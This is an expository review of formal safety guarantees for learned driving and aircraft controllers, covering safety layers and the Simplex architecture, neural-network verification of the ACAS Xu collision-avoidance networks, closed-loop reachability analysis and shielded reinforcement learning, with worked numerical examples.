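# Formal safety guarantees for learned vehicle control, and the safety layer beneath the learned driver

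## What a safety guarantee is and how a safety layer works

An automated vehicle needs a rule for deciding when to brake, change lanes or pull out into traffic. Engineers call this rule a policy, a function that maps what the vehicle observes to an action. In many research systems, the policy is a neural network trained on data. One way to train it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called the agent drives by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Once the policy runs in a vehicle, each action changes what the vehicle observes next, which in turn affects the next action. This cycle is called the closed loop. Whether the vehicle crashes depends on the whole loop over time, so a proof of safety has to cover more than a single output of the network.

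Hoel, Wolff and Laine, of Chalmers University of Technology and the truck maker Volvo Group, raised the question of such a proof in two papers on RL for driving. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) says that guaranteeing safety formally with a learning-based method "is challenging and likely requires an underlying safety layer". *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) calls the possibility of such a guarantee "an open question" and again expects a real vehicle to need the layer. Both papers present this as a judgement in the discussion and support it with one citation, to a book chapter on truck automation. Both are about an agent that estimates its own uncertainty, and they suggest that such an agent would trigger the safety layer less often.

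Later reviews report little change. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA and found that most have no explicit mechanism for safe learning, and therefore no formal guarantee. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the public evidence on end-to-end driving, in which one learned system turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, consists mostly of benchmark scores. They too expect a practical vehicle to need some mechanism that monitors or constrains the learned planner while it drives.

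### What a guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee consists of a property, a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and a mathematical proof that the property holds whenever the model is accurate. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A verification program takes the property, a model of the system and a model of its environment, and reports whether the property holds. If it does not, the program typically also returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

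The property to be proved is often easy to state, but modelling the environment is much harder. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is a precise requirement and, as Seshia and colleagues point out, it does not refer to any learned component. In rush-hour traffic, however, engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter. If they let the modelled road users do almost anything, the verifier reports many crashes that could not happen in reality. If they restrict the behaviour, the proof succeeds but covers fewer real roads. Any guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) includes a specification of the environment in the verification task to make those assumptions explicit.

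Claims of safety also differ in strength. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the motion of a controlled system as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where x is the state (for a car, say, position and speed), u is the control action and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A guarantee that is certain under the model puts a limit on w and proves the property for every disturbance within that limit. A guarantee that is probable under the model gives w a probability distribution and proves that violations are rarer than some stated figure. The figure is only as good as the distribution, and rare disturbances, the ones most likely to cause a crash, are the ones on which engineers have least data.

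Statistical evidence from tests needs no model of the vehicle's motion. Engineers run the vehicle many times, count the failures and infer a failure rate. The inference is valid only if the test runs are representative of later driving, and it is weak for rare events. If 100 independent runs produce no crash, engineers can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above about 3 percent per run. The mathematics covers only the sampling, so it cannot prove how the vehicle will behave in any particular situation.

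### Why a high reward is no proof

RL training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …], where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the expected return is an average, a policy can score well even if it occasionally crashes. For example, a hurried policy might earn 0.02 more reward per trip than a cautious one, before crash penalties, but cause one extra crash in 100,000 trips. With a penalty of 10 per crash, the extra crashes lower the average reward by only 0.0001 per trip, so training favours the hurried policy.

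In this example, raising the penalty above 2,000 reverses the ranking. But Hoel and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that rewards of very different magnitudes create numerical problems that can disrupt training, and that balancing the parts of a complex reward is hard. Training also estimates the average only from situations that the simulator produces, so a situation that never comes up adds nothing to the estimate, however large the penalty. In the 2020 experiments, a standard agent trained only among moving vehicles braked too late for a stationary one.

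A constrained Markov decision process is a more careful formulation that separates safety from reward. Training maximises the reward while keeping the expected safety cost within a limit, E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d, where c measures violations and d is the limit. Schoellig and colleagues class this as a relaxation of safety because it replaces a hard constraint with a bound on an average. A policy can stay within the limit and still crash occasionally. Setting d to zero would forbid crashes in theory, but training can only estimate the expected cost from a sample. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists the guarantees of model-free RL, which learns without any model of the vehicle's dynamics, as "none intrinsic". More than 80 percent of the CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed use model-free RL.

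A policy trained in this way may in fact never crash. The reward simply gives nobody a way of knowing it.

### The safe set and the check on each action

A proof has to account for future states, because a crash can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. If a car is 10 m from a wall at 15 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s², it will hit the wall whatever the policy does next. Control engineers therefore work with a safe set, also known as a control-invariant set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines it as a set in which no state is a failure and every state has an available action that leads to another state in the set.

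A car that is travelling at speed v and can brake at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) = v²/12 metres to stop. The safe set therefore contains every combination of speed and distance to the wall in which the distance is at least v²/12. At 15 m/s the car needs 18.75 m, so if the wall is 30 m away, the car is inside the set with 11.25 m to spare.

A safety layer, also called a shield, safety filter or guard, is a separate component that uses such a set to check the actions a learned policy proposes. Suppose it works in one-second steps. It calculates where the proposed action would put the car at the end of the step. If that state is in the safe set, the layer lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise, a backup policy, here full braking, takes over for that step.

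| State at start of step | Action | Distance left after 1 s | Distance needed after 1 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 15 m/s | Hold speed | 15 m | 18.75 m | Refused |
| 30 m, 15 m/s | Brake at 3 m/s² | 16.5 m | 12 m | Allowed |
| 16.5 m, 12 m/s | Brake at 3 m/s² | 6 m | 6.75 m | Refused |
| 16.5 m, 12 m/s | Brake at 6 m/s² (backup) | 7.5 m | 3 m | Applied |

Holding speed for a second would bring the car 15 m closer to the wall, leaving 15 m when it needs 18.75 m to stop, so the safety layer rejects that action. Braking at 3 m/s² for a second passes the check because it slows the car to 12 m/s and leaves 16.5 m, and stopping from that speed takes 12 m. Another second of the same braking would fail the check, so the backup policy has to act.

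The backup never fails in this model, because full braking shortens the distance needed to stop by exactly as much as the car travels. One second of full braking reduces the speed from v to v − 6 and covers v − 3 metres. The distance needed to stop falls from v²/12 to (v − 6)²/12, which is also a reduction of v − 3 metres. A car that begins the step inside the safe set therefore ends it there. If the speed is below 6 m/s, the car stops during the step, within v²/12 metres.

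Refusing an action outright is the bluntest form of intervention. Schoellig and colleagues also describe layers that search for the acceptable action closest to the one proposed. At 30 m and 15 m/s, braking at about 1.3 m/s² already passes the check, so such a layer would change "hold speed" to mild braking and spare the passengers an emergency stop. Another variant limits how quickly the car may use up its margin. Let b be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, so that the safe set is b ≥ 0. The layer can require that b, an example of a control barrier function, lose no more than, say, half its value in a step. Braking at 3 m/s² would then fail, because it reduces b from 11.25 m to 4.5 m, a loss of 60 percent. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) starts from a layer much like the one in the example. That layer monitors the room that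 would be left if the vehicle began braking now, and blends the policy's command with braking when that room falls below a threshold.

Real traffic is too complex for a formula as short as v²/12. Even one moving car ahead requires an assumption about how hard it may brake, and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules supply one. For more general problems, engineers can compute the largest safe set on a grid of states, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion. A predictive safety layer avoids this computation. Schoellig and colleagues explain that at each step it looks for one backup trajectory that obeys the constraints and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. Many robots can reach such a set by slowing down.

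### The Simplex architecture

The combination of a complex controller, a simple one and a switch is older than deep learning. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and named the control version the Simplex architecture. The design is older than that article. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years before 2017. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says it was first used to let engineers try new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems.

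Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. They then check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails, or if the fast program overruns a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore always correct, however badly the fast program sorts.

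Unlike the output of a sorting program, a steering or braking command cannot be checked for correctness. Sha therefore proposes a weaker check, which is whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that would follow. The system rejects any command that might lead outside this recoverable region and accepts all others without confirming that they are right. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older Boeing 747. The secondary controller is trusted because it is simple and has more than 25 years of service behind it.

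The proof that the whole system is safe uses induction and assumes that the vehicle starts in the safe set. At each step, the safety layer checks whether the learned controller's action would keep the vehicle in that set. If it would, the vehicle takes the action. If not, the backup policy acts instead, and engineers have proved that the backup keeps the vehicle in the set. By induction, the vehicle never leaves the set. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if the controller is a badly trained network or a random number generator.

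The architecture therefore avoids the need to prove properties of a large neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach, and that the runtime layer is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller fully verifiable. In terms of the question Hoel and colleagues posed, the guarantee applies to the vehicle with its safety layer, not to the policy alone.

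Later designs relax parts of the scheme. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe the traditional version as one in which the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. Their design can return control to the neural controller and retrain that controller on the cases it got wrong. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance with checks during operation. They proved this architecture safe as well. In one case study with neural network controllers, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

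### What still has to be trusted

The guarantee now depends on the other components and on the model. In the wall example, an error in a single number can cause a crash. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the layer still assumes 6 m/s². As before, the layer allows the gentle braking in the first step, which leaves the car 16.5 m from the wall at 12 m/s. On the wet road, the car needs 18 m to stop. Even if the backup then brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, although every line of the proof is still correct.

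Engineers can assume a deceleration of 4 m/s² from the start. The car then needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, so the layer rejects the gentle braking immediately. This is safer, but it causes more unnecessary interventions on dry days. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains more generally that the safety theorem holds for any backup policy, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the backup will succeed, but that a weak backup shrinks the safe set and makes the layer intervene often.

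The hardware and software around the check matter as much as the check itself. Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. *Physical AI* (2026) adds two requirements, which are current estimates of the vehicle's state with justified error bounds, and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 7.5 m during a half-second delay, which is two thirds of the spare distance in the example.

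For cars, the estimate of the state may be the weakest of these. The example gave the layer the exact distance to the wall, but a real vehicle has to detect the wall using cameras, radar or lidar, often with a neural network. Seshia and colleagues ask what the formal specification of a component that tells people from other objects would even be. If the safety layer takes its distances from such a network, the proof again depends on a learned component, and the induction holds only as long as the network detects what is there.

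The property can also be too narrow. In the wall model, full braking is always safe because the model includes no car behind. Guan and colleagues note that on a road, emergency braking that triggers too often can cause rear-end collisions, and a layer that is too cautious can keep the vehicle from moving. They ask researchers who use a safety layer to report what triggers it, how often it intervenes, and how much its interventions reduce progress and comfort.

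## Proving a neural network safe: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A safety layer would matter less if engineers could prove that the learned policy never chooses a dangerous action. One of the most studied test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that issues turn advisories when another aircraft comes near. Its designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored them in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017), which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB.

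The system uses seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

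Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because the inputs are continuous and a network could go wrong between any two tested points.

### A property written as inequalities

Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Written out, the property is that if

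1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then

s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder as seen from the drone, and ψ is the intruder's relative heading. Both angles are in radians, so a ψ of π (about 3.14) means the aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second, and s is the score of each advisory.

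To prove the property, a solver searches for an input that violates it, meaning one that meets all the conditions in the first line but gives "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any other. If no such input exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Each hidden neuron in these networks adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get z, then outputs max(0, z), a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When z is positive, the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, the whole network reduces to linear equations. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture, can then determine whether that combination allows a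 violation. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Reluplex puts off the choice for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input x and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose an engineer believes that the output y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The solver looks for an x in that range with y between 0.5 and 1. It stores two values for each neuron, the sum z and the output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from the value that z should produce.

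1. The search starts with every value at zero. This breaks the requirement on y, so the solver raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y has to equal h₁ + h₂, the solver raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is still 0, which contradicts h₁ = max(0, z₁). The solver raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ equals x, x becomes 0.5 and z₂ becomes −0.5. The second neuron's output should then be 0, and it already is.

Every equation now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample to the engineer's claim. The solver found it without splitting the problem into cases.

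Proving a true property takes more work. Suppose the claim is that y never reaches 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver can keep repairing values without success, so after a set number of repairs it splits the problem into two cases, according to whether one neuron is active or inactive. If the first neuron is active, x is at least 0. The second neuron's sum, −x, is then at most 0, so that neuron outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1. Since y can't reach 1.5 in either case, the property is proved. The solver needed only one split, rather than a separate check of all four combinations of the two neurons' states.

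Splitting only when necessary also makes the ACAS Xu networks manageable. Katz and colleagues had the solver split on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. Often, once the solver had split on about 10 percent of the neurons, the bounds it had derived settled the rest. Checking Property 3 took 52,080 splits across the 42 networks it applies to.

### What the proofs cost

No shortcut works for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be very hard, because ReLU neurons can encode logic. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

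1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is a logical "or" built from one ReLU. By combining such pieces, Katz and colleagues turned any instance of 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem about logical formulas, into a question about a network. Unless P = NP, no method can answer all such questions in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

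Proof times varied widely. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks in 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the solver timed out on the other four. After 11 hours, Reluplex also found a violation of property 8, an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. On a set of eight simpler problems, Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each, while no general-purpose solver solved more than three, even with four hours for each problem.

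Katz and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of these results. To save time, Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The program monitors the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large, but this does not guarantee that every property it reports as proved is true.

### Bound propagation and current tools

Researchers have continued to develop Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Many of the strongest tools now rely on a different technique, bound propagation combined with branch and bound. Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output. For the two-neuron network, it gives the following.

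| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Calculated range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The calculation in the first row doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can never both be 1, so its upper limit of 2 is too loose to rule out 1.5. Splitting the range of x in half fixes this, because each half gives an upper limit of 1. Branch and bound repeats this step, discarding every part for which the bounds prove the property and splitting the rest again, either by input range or by the state of a neuron.

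The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2025 edition of the annual verification competition in this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool tracks linear functions instead of plain ranges, which gives tighter bounds, and runs much of its computation on graphics processors. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Applying the ten properties to the relevant networks yields 186 problems, and each tool gets 116 seconds per problem.

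Most of these problems are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the faster tools complete many ACAS Xu proofs in a second or two. On a typical problem, the recorded times range from 0.3 to 24 seconds. A few problems are still so hard that many of the tools return no answer.

The competition has also moved to much larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while one image classifier in the 2025 set has 138 million. The verification programs can contain errors, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a correct one. One set of problems consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof of one probably has a bug.

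### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these proofs concerns a single output of a single network, so proving property 3 falls far short of proving that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Two aircraft approaching each other at 980 and 960 feet per second cover the 1,800 feet between them in 0.93 seconds. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude. If the aircraft are level with each other, a near collision is therefore unavoidable whatever the network advises, and property 3 can still hold because the network gives the right advice, though too late.

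The important question is whether the drone can ever get into that position while following the networks' advisories. Answering it requires analyzing the closed loop, in which a network, possibly a different one each time, issues a new advisory every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to do this for all encounters within the system's operating range.

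The analysis assumes conditions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone's sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system would have to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions. The analysis checks for collisions once per second.

Bak and Tran avoided most of the difficulty of analysing the networks by rounding the input positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Every situation within a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, which can be found with one ordinary run of the network, however complicated the network is. Their program works backwards from a set of collision states. It calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued that advisory. It repeats this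 until no earlier states remain, which proves that the collisions in that set cannot occur, or until it reaches a state outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km), which completes a path from a normal start to a collision.

Bak and Tran first divided the collision states into 1,267,200 sets, with grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. They usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding the inputs might have caused these collisions, so they replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact inputs. The aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

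In one of these encounters, the intruder approaches from behind. The drone is already moving away from the intruder's straight path and would avoid a collision without any advisory, but the system commands a turn that takes the drone back into that path. In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passes directly behind the drone, and the input θ jumps from −π to π although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran regard this jump as a likely cause. It is an error in how the networks represent the world, and testing a single plausible-looking advisory would be unlikely to expose it.

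Simulation can find such failures, but mainly the common ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference changed, there were about 7 collisions in all 150 million encounters, and the drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of them. The backward analysis found a collision in which the drone flew at 964 feet per second.

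They did prove the system with rounded inputs safe for part of the range. If the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it avoids collision with every intruder that meets the assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not carry over to the original networks, which receive exact inputs, but engineers could make it apply by building the rounding into the aircraft. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are weak evidence about any later version of ACAS Xu. But they do show that years of successful proofs about single outputs had not settled whether the system prevents collisions.

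### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

Other researchers work forwards, without rounding the inputs. They start from a set of initial states and calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the system could occupy at a given time. At each control step, the program bounds the network's possible outputs and then the motion that could result. The calculated set has to be somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess carries over into the next step. After many steps, the set can become so large that it overlaps the unsafe region even though no real trajectory goes there.

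In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 problems of this kind. The largest problems have 12 state variables, and no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

| Problem | State variables | Controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
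| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min; one was inconclusive |
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance, least favourable pilot response | 3, plus the previous advisory | 9 networks with 5 layers of 20 | 10 s | Two tools proved it for one of four descent rates and found violations for the other three |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool solved it |

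The cruise-control problem is the closest to driving. A neural network controls the acceleration of a car travelling at about 30 m/s behind another that suddenly begins to brake at about 2 m/s². The tools proved that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. The proof assumes an initial gap of 79 to 100 metres, both speeds known to within 0.2 m/s, a single lane, and exact measurements of distance and relative speed. This is a closed-loop proof, but it covers only one mild manoeuvre.

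Size alone does not determine the difficulty. The docking problem has few variables and simple dynamics, but its safety limit on speed depends nonlinearly on distance, and it has remained unsolved for another year. For the quadrotor, one tool had to divide the initial states into 1,024 parts, and another succeeded only after shrinking the initial range of each position and velocity a hundredfold. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although one tool has become much faster. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports some further progress with CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound tool, which solved discrete-time versions of a 12-variable airplane problem and a six-variable attitude-control problem that one of the established tools left undecided.

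### Why a camera makes the problem different

More computing power alone would not extend these proofs to a car that drives by camera, because the safety property must be stated in terms of the network's inputs. In property 3, "an intruder is straight ahead and approaching" becomes five conditions on five numbers. A similar property for a car might be that the policy brakes if a pedestrian is on the road ahead. But the inputs to this network are the brightness values of pixels, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as a condition on them. Pedestrians differ in size, clothing and posture, and may be half hidden behind a parked van. Any program that could decide which images contain a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the question that Seshia and colleagues raised about how to specify such a detector also blocks verification of the driving policy.

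Bak and Tran's rounding does not help here either, because it relies on five inputs giving a manageable number of grid cells. Even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and rounding each to one of two levels would still leave 2⁸¹¹² possible images. The learned drivers that Guan and colleagues survey may take in several cameras, lidar, radar, maps and route instructions at once. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the current challenges in verifying neural networks.

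Researchers who verify image networks usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image x and show that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no value differs from x by more than a small amount δ:

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ implies label(x′) = label(x).

This property is popular because it needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it is much weaker. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, a robustness proof only shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every nearly identical one. The permitted changes are also small. In one of the 2025 competition's image tasks, δ is 1/255 of the full brightness range, while a pedestrian taking a single step changes many pixels by far more than that. The competition also includes an object detector, a heavily reduced version of YOLOv2 for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved for it is that at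 least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the same object after a small disturbance.

A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a second neural network. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak contributed a problem of this kind to the 2025 competition, based on a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A generator network, trained to imitate the camera, produces an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent variations in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller makes a single network with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe the task as proving that, within each region of these inputs, the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. Engineers can then use the formula, with its error margin,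 to approximate the controller.

In a related driving problem from the same group, a generator network produces images of a vehicle at a specified distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the specified distance for a small range of distances and surroundings. Here the condition "a vehicle is 20 metres ahead" can be written as an inequality, because the distance is an input to the generator.

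This method assumes that the generator can produce every image the real camera might record, because the proof covers only images the generator can produce. Four or five numbers cannot describe every combination of low sun, wet asphalt, dirt on the lens and an unfamiliar vehicle. If the generator never produces a trailer lying on its side, the proof does not cover one. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but this only tests samples. Proving that no real image is missing would again require a mathematical description of everything the camera could see.

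## Training a policy inside a proven safe set

The ACAS Xu proofs check a finished network for mistakes. Engineers can instead work out which actions are safe before training, and let the agent choose only among those as it learns. The guarantee then covers the policy and its safety layer together, as in the Simplex architecture. Because the layer is active during training, the agent can also learn to drive well within the layer's limits.

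### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues computed the permitted actions from a finite model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the states that could follow each action. An algorithm first marks the states that violate the safety property, such as a collision. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield removes any action that could lead to a marked state.

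Suppose a road is divided into cells, and at each step a car can change its speed by at most one cell per step before it moves. A car travelling at three cells per step, with two free cells between it and a wall, can brake to two and move forward two cells without crashing. At the next step it has no free cells and can slow only to one, so it hits the wall. The algorithm's first pass marks the state with no free cells and a speed of two, and the second pass marks the state with two free cells and a speed of three. With three free cells, a car at the same speed can still stop if it brakes immediately, so the shield allows only braking.

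Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a system with this design never reaches a violation if it starts in an unmarked state, whatever the agent proposes. They also proved that the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate both results in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

Both results depend on a strict definition of safety. The shield blocks any action with a nonzero probability of leading to a violation. At a real junction, a hidden pedestrian might step out at almost any moment, so a strict shield could leave the car with no permitted action.

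### Shields that allow a small risk

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, allowed a limited risk instead. They modelled a left turn at a junction without traffic lights as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For each state s and action a, they then calculated the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision:

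P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. P is 1 once the car has completed the turn and 0 after a collision. The calculation repeats this update until the values converge. The agent may then choose any action for which P(s, a) exceeds 0.9999. If none does, the car takes the safest action.

The car could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². Bouton and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 simulated turns. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average number of time steps to complete the turn.

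| Policy | One pedestrian | One other car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00%, 77 steps | 0.00%, 76 steps | 0.00%, 87 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Ordinary RL | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| RL among permitted actions | 0.00%, 17 steps | 0.00%, 22 steps | 0.00%, 28 steps |

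The random policy shows that the safety comes from the permitted actions, not from what the agent has learned. RL then makes the car about three to four times faster without causing a collision.

Bouton and colleagues conclude that the trained policy meets the 0.9999 threshold, but checking actions one at a time does not establish this. P(s, a) assumes that the car follows the safest possible policy after action a, but the agent may take another slightly risky action at the next step. If each of the 28 steps in an average turn used the full allowance of 0.0001, the risk for the whole turn would be about 0.28 percent, or 28 times the limit. The simulations don't establish it either, since 10,000 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 0.03 percent, which is three times the limit.

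The safety guarantee has a further gap when both a car and a pedestrian are present. A joint model would have about 23 million states, so Bouton and colleagues solved the two problems separately and permitted only the actions that were acceptable in both. But an action can pass both checks and still be unsafe, if the vehicle must then accelerate to avoid the car and brake to avoid the pedestrian. When no action passed both checks, the vehicle braked hard, which they say is always safe in their scenario.

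Heck and colleagues found the same accumulation of risk in a related family of shields that check one action at a time. They also proved that no shield can fully solve the problem by monitoring the agent's choices as they happen. Suppose a car arrives at junction A or junction B with equal probability. At either one it can wait, which is safe, or go, which causes a crash. The permitted crash probability is 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. A policy that goes at only one junction, whether A or B, crashes with probability 0.5 and is acceptable, but a policy that goes at both always crashes.

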